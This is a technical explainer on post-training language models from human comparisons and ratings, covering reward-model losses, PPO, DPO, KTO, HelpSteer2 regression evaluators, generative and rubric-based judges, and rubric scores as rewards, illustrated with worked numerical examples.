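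$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5.

Training chooses the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As in SFT, this means minimising a negative logarithm. For a prompt $x$ with better response $y_w$ and worse response $y_l$, the loss is

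$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the ice example, suppose the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that A wins is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the predicted chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If A were three points ahead, the loss would be only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly or scores closely.

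The ranking of A, B, C and D yields six comparisons. The ratings yield only five, because B and C tie with a rating of 5. Such ties can hide real preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate responses and also to compare them in pairs. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response.

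A developer can also fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as if the annotator picked the best of four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of each pick is the exponential of the chosen response's reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still available. With rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1, the three picks have probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.73. Multiplying them gives the observed order a probability of 24%, compared with 4% if every order were equally likely. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

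### Scores that have no common zero

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding the same amount $f(x)$ to every reward for prompt $x$ doesn't change it. If the reward model gave A a reward of 11.5 and B a reward of 10.5, the predicted chance that A wins would still be 0.73. More comparisons of the same kind therefore can't reveal the offset.

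OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the annotators' demonstrations scored 0 on average. This sets the average level but cannot correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt.

However, the offsets do not change the policy that reinforcement learning aims for. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the previous section's formula for that policy, adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, and the constant $Z$ cancels that factor.

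### Using the strength of a preference

In the basic loss, a narrow win and a crushing one count the same. Many annotators record how much better the winner is, and two variants of the loss use this information. Wang and colleagues had annotators choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which they coded as a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, subtracts a number that grows with this strength from the difference in rewards:

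$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the whole loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

For a pair whose rewards differ by 1, the losses are as follows.

| Loss | Slightly better ($m=1$) | Much better ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 |

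The margin loss stays high until the winner leads by considerably more than $m$, so it assumes that the annotators' scale and the reward scale correspond. The scaled loss avoids that assumption and has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the dataset three times.

Wang and colleagues tested all three losses on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad response that the reward model must tell apart. The basic and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the basic, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. Strength of preference therefore helps a little, but how much depends on the method of using it. The margin also improved Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, mainly on clearly different responses, but Lambert reports that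 Meta removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as training grew larger.

The strength of a preference also predicts how often a reward model will be right. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they called "significantly better" and on 54.7% of those they called "negligibly better" or were unsure about, where chance would give 50%. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the policy. Failing to separate two equally good answers does little harm, but a reward model that prefers D to A would train the policy toward the worse answer.

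### Training the policy against the reward model

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, which for InstructGPT is the SFT model. The logarithm measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the starting model, and its average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence.

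Suppose response A has 50 tokens and the policy now makes each of them 1.5 times as probable as before. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole response is then $50 \times \ln 1.5$, or about 20. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty is 0.4, so A's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.1. The penalty limits over-optimisation by keeping the policy near the kinds of text used to train the reward model.

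OpenAI optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The simple update from the first section weights a whole response by its score minus a baseline. PPO instead estimates a separate weight for each token and limits how far one batch can move the policy. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, 512 prompts in InstructGPT's case. The program records the probability that the policy gave each token.
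2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model estimates, at every point in a response, how much reward is still to come. OpenAI started this model as a copy of the reward model.
4. The program uses these estimates to calculate each token's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the value model expected.
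5. The program changes the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit.
6. The changed policy writes responses to the next batch.

The reward model gives only one score for the whole response. In response D, a good value model would lower its estimate of that score at the words "trapped air bubbles", so these tokens would get a negative advantage while the correct sentence before them would not.

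The limit in step 5 comes from the quantity that PPO maximises for each token:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. The clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.40 and a positive advantage, the quantity stops growing once the probability reaches 0.48, so the token no longer influences the update. With a negative advantage, its influence stops once the probability falls to 0.32. The limit doesn't apply when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, so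 training can still correct it.

Without such a limit, several steps on one batch could change the policy so much that the batch would no longer represent what the policy writes. InstructGPT's training made eight small updates from each batch before the policy wrote new responses.

PPO takes a lot of computing resources because it uses four models at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. Lambert describes a simpler method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which drops the value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. If the policy wrote the four ice responses and they received rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1, the advantages would be 1.67 for A, 0.33 for B, −0.33 for C and −1.67 for D. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, so training lowers the probability of D's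 correct sentence along with its false one. Any offset $f(x)$ in the rewards cancels because the baseline comes from responses to the same prompt.

InstructGPT's results were strong evidence for the pipeline. Annotators preferred responses from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons with the SFT model from the first stage. This does not show that RLHF beats the filtered fine-tuning of the previous section, because the gain reflects 33,000 additional ranked prompts as well as reinforcement learning, and the SFT model was not trained on the top-ranked responses.

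Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these declines by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for giving high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. Annotators liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without this term.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

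As the policy improves, its responses become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model can quickly become less accurate. Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from the latest Llama 2 models every week and trained new reward models on them. It gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in all, while OpenAI's annotators ranked responses to 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. The reward models were still improving with more data when the project ended.

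Meta trained five successive versions of the policy this way. For the first few, it selected the best of n responses from the largest model and used them for SFT. It added PPO only at the end. A team can therefore accept the argument for comparisons and a reward model without accepting the one for PPO.

The rounds of selection made the third version, which was trained only on samples from the second, worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta's researchers then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and found that this restored performance.

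### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or generating any text during training. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which the previous section used to justify exponential weights:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

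The formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns it round and gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it's another case of the $f(x)$ that cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Putting this expression for the reward into that loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

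$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss is computed entirely from the probabilities that two language models assign to responses already in the dataset. The policy's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as the reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

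At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that A beats B is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. For the prediction to reach 0.73, as the reward model's did above, the two terms must differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to raise the odds of writing A rather than B by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For a 50-token response this is a modest change, equivalent to making each of A's tokens 22% more probable. With $\beta = 1$, a factor of 2.7 is enough. As in RLHF, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

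One training step moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The bracket makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. SFT on A performs only the first half of this. The factor in front is 0.5 at the beginning, falls to 0.27 once the winner is ahead by 1, and approaches 1 if the policy has the pair badly out of order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

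The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. DPO on A and B might then shift probability to a third response that no annotator has compared with either.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO fairly directly on summarisation. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Fine-tuning only on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model, which suggests that the rejected summaries contained useful information.

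Their evidence on dialogue is weaker. They tried a publicly available PPO model but found no setting that made it beat the untrained base model, so they used best-of-128 selection as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better, without generating 128 responses to every question.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports supporters' view that DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF and trains more stably. Another practical advantage, shared with SFT, is that a team can inspect every response before training begins. However, the policy never gets feedback on its own new responses, and a later section examines how much this matters. According to Lambert, DPO produced no notable models for several months after its publication in May 2023, until developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular among developers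 of open models.

### Learning from approval and rejection

Collecting pairs takes a lot of work because someone has to read two responses to the same prompt. Many products instead collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

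They arrived at it after running a simplified version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, this performed as well as DPO on all the models they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. They reasoned that if such crude rewards worked that well, comparisons might be unnecessary.

KTO measures how far the policy has moved towards a response with the log-ratio $r_\theta = \log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$. It then assigns the response a value:

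$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The loss is $\lambda_D - v$ for an approved response and $\lambda_U - v$ for a rejected one, so training raises $v$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the relative importance of approvals and rejections. The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the other response in a pair. It is defined as the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, which the program estimates by matching each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios.

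The reference point discourages crude solutions, such as making any short text about science more likely. This would raise $r_\theta$ for response A, but it would also raise $z_0$, so the value would hardly change. To raise the value substantially, the policy has to learn what distinguishes A from other text.

A developer can convert ratings into this format with a cut-off. In the ice example, a cut-off of 5 makes A, B and C desirable and D undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the desirable examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones, so D should get two to three times the weight of each of the others. They also suggest giving extreme ratings more weight, which would preserve some of the difference between A's 7 and B's 5.

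KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it used the same preference data with the pairings removed. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. In another test, a model of 7 billion parameters trained with KTO on only 10% of the desirable examples still did better than the same model trained with DPO.

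To rule out a hidden benefit from paired data, a model was also trained on only one response per prompt. It beat reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. All these results come from research datasets, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of a live product could be noisier.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO handles noisy labels better than DPO because examples with an extreme log-ratio hardly affect its updates. If someone approved D by mistake and the policy already gives D a very low probability, the label has little effect on training with KTO. DPO would give a wrongly ordered pair the most weight. But under KTO, a correct label that is hard to learn, such as approval of an unusual but excellent explanation, may also have little effect.

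The same experiments included score conditioning, which puts a quality label in the prompt. It performed worse than DPO, and the gap was statistically significant for models with 13 billion parameters or more. But none of the methods tested improved much on plain SFT for models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the choice of method may matter less for small models.

### Comparisons in current post-training

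Developers still collect comparisons on a large scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset, contains more than 40,000 human judgments on general, scientific, programming and multilingual tasks. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier results. Both benchmarks test whether a model can identify the better response. Researchers have also found new uses for single-response labels. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and mentions as an advantage that KTO tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

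Developers now combine comparisons with other training signals. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert divides the training that follows pre-training into SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He describes preference training as mainly for style and qualities that are hard to quantify. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million SFT examples, then about a million comparisons that included its own responses, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Of these three stages, training on comparisons improved its conversation most. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used both preference reward models and checks of whether answers to reasoning problems were correct.

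In many recent recipes, developers first train separate specialists, for example one per domain, with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. They then train a single model on its own responses, with the specialists as teachers. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each. Lambert notes that recipes still differ widely between developers, and that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computation.

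## The case for training an evaluator on the ratings

A rating records how good an annotator found a response, and ratings on separate attributes also record what was good about it. Supporters of training an evaluator conclude that a model should learn to predict the ratings. Filtered fine-tuning uses a rating only to decide whether a response enters the training set, and a ranking omits how much better one response is than another. An evaluator can train on every rated response, good or bad, and learn the whole scale. It can then rate responses that no annotator has read.

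Developers build evaluators in two main ways. A regression reward model outputs numbers, while a generative evaluator writes an explanation followed by a score.

### Predicting the rating as a number

Like a reward model for comparisons, a regression reward model is a language model with a new last layer. This linear layer takes the model's internal representation of the text at the end of the response, a long list of numbers $h$, and computes a weighted sum for each attribute $k$:

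$$\hat{s}_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Training adjusts these weights, along with the rest of the model, to minimise the average squared difference between the predictions and the annotators' ratings $s_k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2$$

In the ice example, response B's rating of 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 becomes 4/6, or 0.67, on a scale of 0 to 1. If the model predicts 0.80, the loss is 0.018. The same prediction for D, whose rating of 2 becomes 0.17, gives a loss of 0.40, which is more than twenty times as large, so squaring the error concentrates training on large mistakes.

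Each record needs only one response, and the ratings set a common zero point across prompts, which comparisons do not. If annotators used the scale consistently, a prediction of 0.67 means the same for the ice question as for any other prompt.

Squared error also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Ordinal regression, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes, drops this assumption. The model outputs one hidden score $s$, and training also learns thresholds that divide the possible scores into intervals, one for each rating. The probability of a rating of $k$ or lower is

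$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - s)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the upper threshold for rating $k$. Suppose B's hidden score is 1 and the interval for a 5 runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The probability of a 5 is then $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.24, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 1.41. If annotators give a 7 to responses of widely differing quality, the model can learn a wide interval for it.

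### HelpSteer2

The best-documented dataset for regression is HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues built at NVIDIA. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

At least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each response. When their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more annotators rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. The team also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where large differences remained. About half of the annotations were excluded from the final dataset.

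Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. In the version they used, it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average if their ratings were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the squaring, a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

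| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality control | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Part of the rise came from clearer instructions. Annotators had been unsure, for example, whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation. But the last row excludes the samples with the most disagreement, so 0.791 overstates how well two annotators would agree on a new response.

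Agreement on coherence stayed low, with a kappa of 0.428, probably because nearly all the responses were coherent. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so even randomly paired ratings would be close together, and small differences between annotators lower kappa a lot.

The annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so even these ratings involve some comparison. Wang and colleagues found that rating them consecutively gave better-calibrated scores.

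The cleaning seems to have helped. On RewardBench, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The same model scored 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. The responses in HelpSteer2 also came from stronger models, so better annotation may explain only part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues argue that rating attributes separately keeps a reward model from treating length as quality. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained on comparisons can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. A model trained to predict both verbosity and helpfulness can learn to distinguish them. In the ice example, it could rate the five-paragraph response B as highly verbose but less helpful than the two-sentence response A.

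To get a single reward, they then combined three of the predictions:

$$R = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

The formula does not include verbosity, so length does not directly increase a response's reward. A developer who wants shorter answers can add verbosity with a negative weight without collecting new ratings.

However, verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so training on helpfulness alone would also have done little to teach a model to reward length. Rating both correctness and helpfulness added little information, since the two had a correlation of 0.94.

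### When annotators disagree

The mean of the ratings is the prediction with the lowest squared error, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose half the annotators give B a 7 because they enjoy the detail and half give it a 3 because the question was simple, while everyone gives C a 5. The best prediction for both responses is 5, even though the annotators disagree about B.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how much this matters by restoring the ratings that HelpSteer2 had discarded. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where they reported only ties and slight preferences. A hand-labelled sample suggests that the disagreements often involved taste, since length played a part in 44% of them and formatting in 32%, compared with 24% for errors in the responses. Discarding contested ratings therefore removes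 real differences between readers as well as careless ratings.

The regression model they trained on the annotators' majority rating for each response mostly missed these differences. On average, it scored the better response 1.57 points higher when annotators agreed and 1.22 points higher when they disagreed. Reinforcement learning on such scores would push the policy towards one group's taste almost as strongly as towards a view everyone shares.

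One reply is that comparisons have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model could tell a contested pair from an agreed one. Regression and Bradley–Terry models both scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Ratings also allow a remedy, because a model can predict what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 instead of predicting a single number. For B, it could predict a peak at each end of the scale. This model identified the contested pair 65% of the time. It predicted which response annotators preferred with 65.9% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the better of the two regression models. A developer could use it to find contested examples and leave them out or treat them separately, but at 65% it would still miss many.

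Separate attributes might also help, since two people can agree that B is long but disagree about whether that is good. HelpSteer2 gives this little support, because its annotators agreed less on verbosity than on helpfulness.

### Evaluators that explain their scores

A generative evaluator trains with the ordinary SFT loss. Its input contains the rubric, the prompt and the response, and its target is a written judgment ending in a score. For response D, the record could be:

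| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Rate from 1 to 7 for correctness, completeness and brevity |
| Prompt | Why does ice float on water? |
| Response | D |
| Target | "The response is brief and covers both points, but trapped air bubbles are not the reason ice is less dense. Score: 2" |

The main advantage of a generative evaluator over a regression model is that it takes the rubric as input, so it can apply a new rubric without further training. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2 can predict only that dataset's five attributes. People can also read the evaluator's explanation and check whether the score follows from it.

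The SFT loss is less suited to teaching the model to predict the score. It depends only on the probability of the correct token, so if the correct score for response D is 2, the loss is the same whether the model predicts 3 or 7, as long as it gives 2 the same probability. The score is also only one token among perhaps hundreds, so most of the loss comes from the explanation.

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, built a small training set for such evaluators from 45 public datasets with more than 4 million examples:

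1. They chose 20,000 varied examples, some with a rating from 1 to 5, some with a choice between two responses and some with a true-or-false verdict.
2. Where an example had no rubric, they added one from a template or had GPT-4.1 mini write it.
3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning, a score and a short explanation for each example.
4. They discarded the examples where R1's score differed from the original label, which left about 14,000.
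5. For a smaller version, they also discarded the examples that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000.

Step 4 ensures that the reasoning leads to the label, but it also removes the cases where R1 and the human annotators disagreed. Human judgment may have been most useful in those cases.

Fine-tuning on the 14,000 examples had the following effects on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model:

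| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, choosing the better response | 74.0% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| RewardBench, choosing the better response | 81.8% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| FeedbackBench, rank correlation with reference ratings | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| XSUM, judging whether summaries are faithful | 75.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 68.5% |

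The small model improved the most, mainly at choosing between responses. It hardly improved on FeedbackBench, which tests how well a model rates a single response, and it became worse at judging whether a news summary was faithful to the article. These results support training evaluators, but they are weak evidence that the training teaches a model to rate on an absolute scale.

The reasoning in the targets was essential. In a scaled-down version of the training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 83.5% on RM-Bench with complete targets and 71.2% without the reasoning, which is worse than with no training. Leaving out the rubrics lowered the score to 76.3%, while leaving out the short explanation after the reasoning made almost no difference. A team that collects only numerical ratings would therefore need another source of reasoning to train an evaluator this way.

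### Learning to apply a rubric

An evaluator can also predict each criterion of a rubric separately. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to complete a user's request. The best evidence of success was whether the agent's code remained in the final version of the project, but only 4,266 of 150,290 training examples had this label.

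The team therefore had OpenAI's o3 model check every example against a rubric of 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstanding the request, or a frustrated reply from the user. The team did not show o3 whether the code survived. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a prediction layer to predict the 24 features for every example, and to predict success for the examples that had that label. This critic takes about 1 second per example, compared with 17 seconds for o3, and does not write an explanation.

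In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it. They started with pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They gave both responses to a language model, which wrote criteria to explain the preference. These included hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and more general principles, such as original expression. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the team kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the known preference.

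SFT on this data produced Rubric-RM, which has 8 billion parameters in each of its two parts. It averaged 70.1 across benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without the training. However, Rubric-RM only chooses between two responses, and Liu, Xu and colleagues describe absolute scoring with rubrics as an open problem.

SFT trains the rubric writer to imitate existing rubrics, whether or not they help anyone judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds reinforcement learning after SFT. Its system, Rubric-ARM, trains the judge and the rubric writer in turn, keeping the other fixed. The judge is rewarded for predicting the known preference and for addressing every criterion. The rubric writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict.

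This raised the average from 70.1 to 74.8. Training the rubric writer first in each round gave only 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer misleading rewards. Rubric-ARM also took 34 seconds for 100 prompts, while Rubric-RM took 105, mainly because Rubric-ARM's rubrics are shorter.

A much smaller evaluator can be enough when the rubric already exists. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters one response and one criterion at a time. They compared its written yes/no verdicts with those of a probe, a linear layer that predicts the verdict from the model's internal representation. They trained the probe on verdicts from GPT-4o and left the language model unchanged.

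On science questions, the written verdicts scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. SFT on GPT-4o's verdicts raised this to 0.71, but the probe reached 0.84 without SFT. The small model apparently represented whether a response met a criterion much better than it could express it in writing. The probe still scored 0.81 when trained on only 100 questions. It was judged against GPT-4o's labels, though, which matched people's labels about 91% of the time in a human check of another dataset.

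### Putting the evaluator to work

A trained evaluator can filter SFT data by an absolute threshold. For example, a team could score a million unrated responses with a regression model and keep every one above 0.9. A single cut-off makes sense because the scores are comparable across prompts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a related method, using their critic to select the 3,673 most promising examples for fine-tuning a coding agent. The agent then solved 239 of 500 programming tasks, compared with 233 before fine-tuning and 231 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. The critic's advantage is small enough to be chance. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples whose code had actually survived worked better, with 252 tasks solved.

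Using the critic to choose among several samples worked better. For tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed, random choice picked a successful attempt 57.9% of the time and the critic 73.8%. A critic trained only on survival labels picked one 63.6% of the time, so learning the 24 features helped. Learning them also helped the critic judge attempts by different agents. When choosing among four attempts, the survival-only critic did 7.0 points better than chance on one Claude model and 8.1 points worse on another, while the full critic beat chance on both.

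The version trained with squared error to predict what share of the code would survive chose a successful attempt only 45.6% of the time, worse than chance. The versions that predicted success as a yes/no label did far better. This is a reason for caution about training an evaluator on ratings by regression, although the share of surviving code is a much noisier target than a carefully checked rating.

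The critic can also reduce the number of attempts needed by accepting the first one that scores above 0.5. This beat random choice by 17.7 points and used 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight. But much of the gain may not come from the critic's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, because the squared-error version gained 12.8 points by the same measure even though it chose worse than chance among eight attempts.

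Finally, an evaluator can provide the training signal for a policy. Anugraha and colleagues used an R3 evaluator to label pairs for DPO, which raised a small model's score on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, from 15.7 to 23.5. Using an evaluator more than three times as large raised it to 23.3. Rubric-ARM, which only compares responses, can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. It judges each new response against a reference response from the same policy, once in each order, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons the new response wins.

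Xie and colleagues used their probes as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy answering science questions. GPT-4o graded the results by rubric score:

| Evaluator used as the reward | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| 1.7B model with a probe | 0.643 |
| 8B model with a probe | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing verdicts | 0.594 |

The small probe produced the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of judging, compared with 25 for the written verdicts. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final grades, which may favour the probe. However, in a blind check by the research team, people preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases.

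The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the small one did on fixed responses, but it trained a worse policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that it gave too many responses nearly the maximum score. If every response in a batch scores about 0.98, each score is close to the average, so the update reinforces almost nothing.

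## The case for using rubric scores directly as the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a mechanical check as the reward, such as running tests on code. When no program can check the response, as with the ice question, supporters of rubric rewards write a rubric for each prompt, have a language model grade the policy's responses with it, and use the score as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat problems with checkable answers as a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is right.

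Developers can start without collecting any comparisons, and anyone can read the standard behind the reward. Developers can also correct that standard directly. If the policy's explanations of floating ice become too thin, a developer can raise the weight of completeness from 2 to 3 and continue training. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no such number to edit, so the developer would have to collect comparisons that favour complete answers and refit the model. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe explains that this matters for safety training because developers revise their safety rules often, and under ordinary RLHF each revision means adjusting or replacing the comparisons.

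Rubrics can also supplement a mechanical check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. A check of the answer alone would give those solutions full reward.

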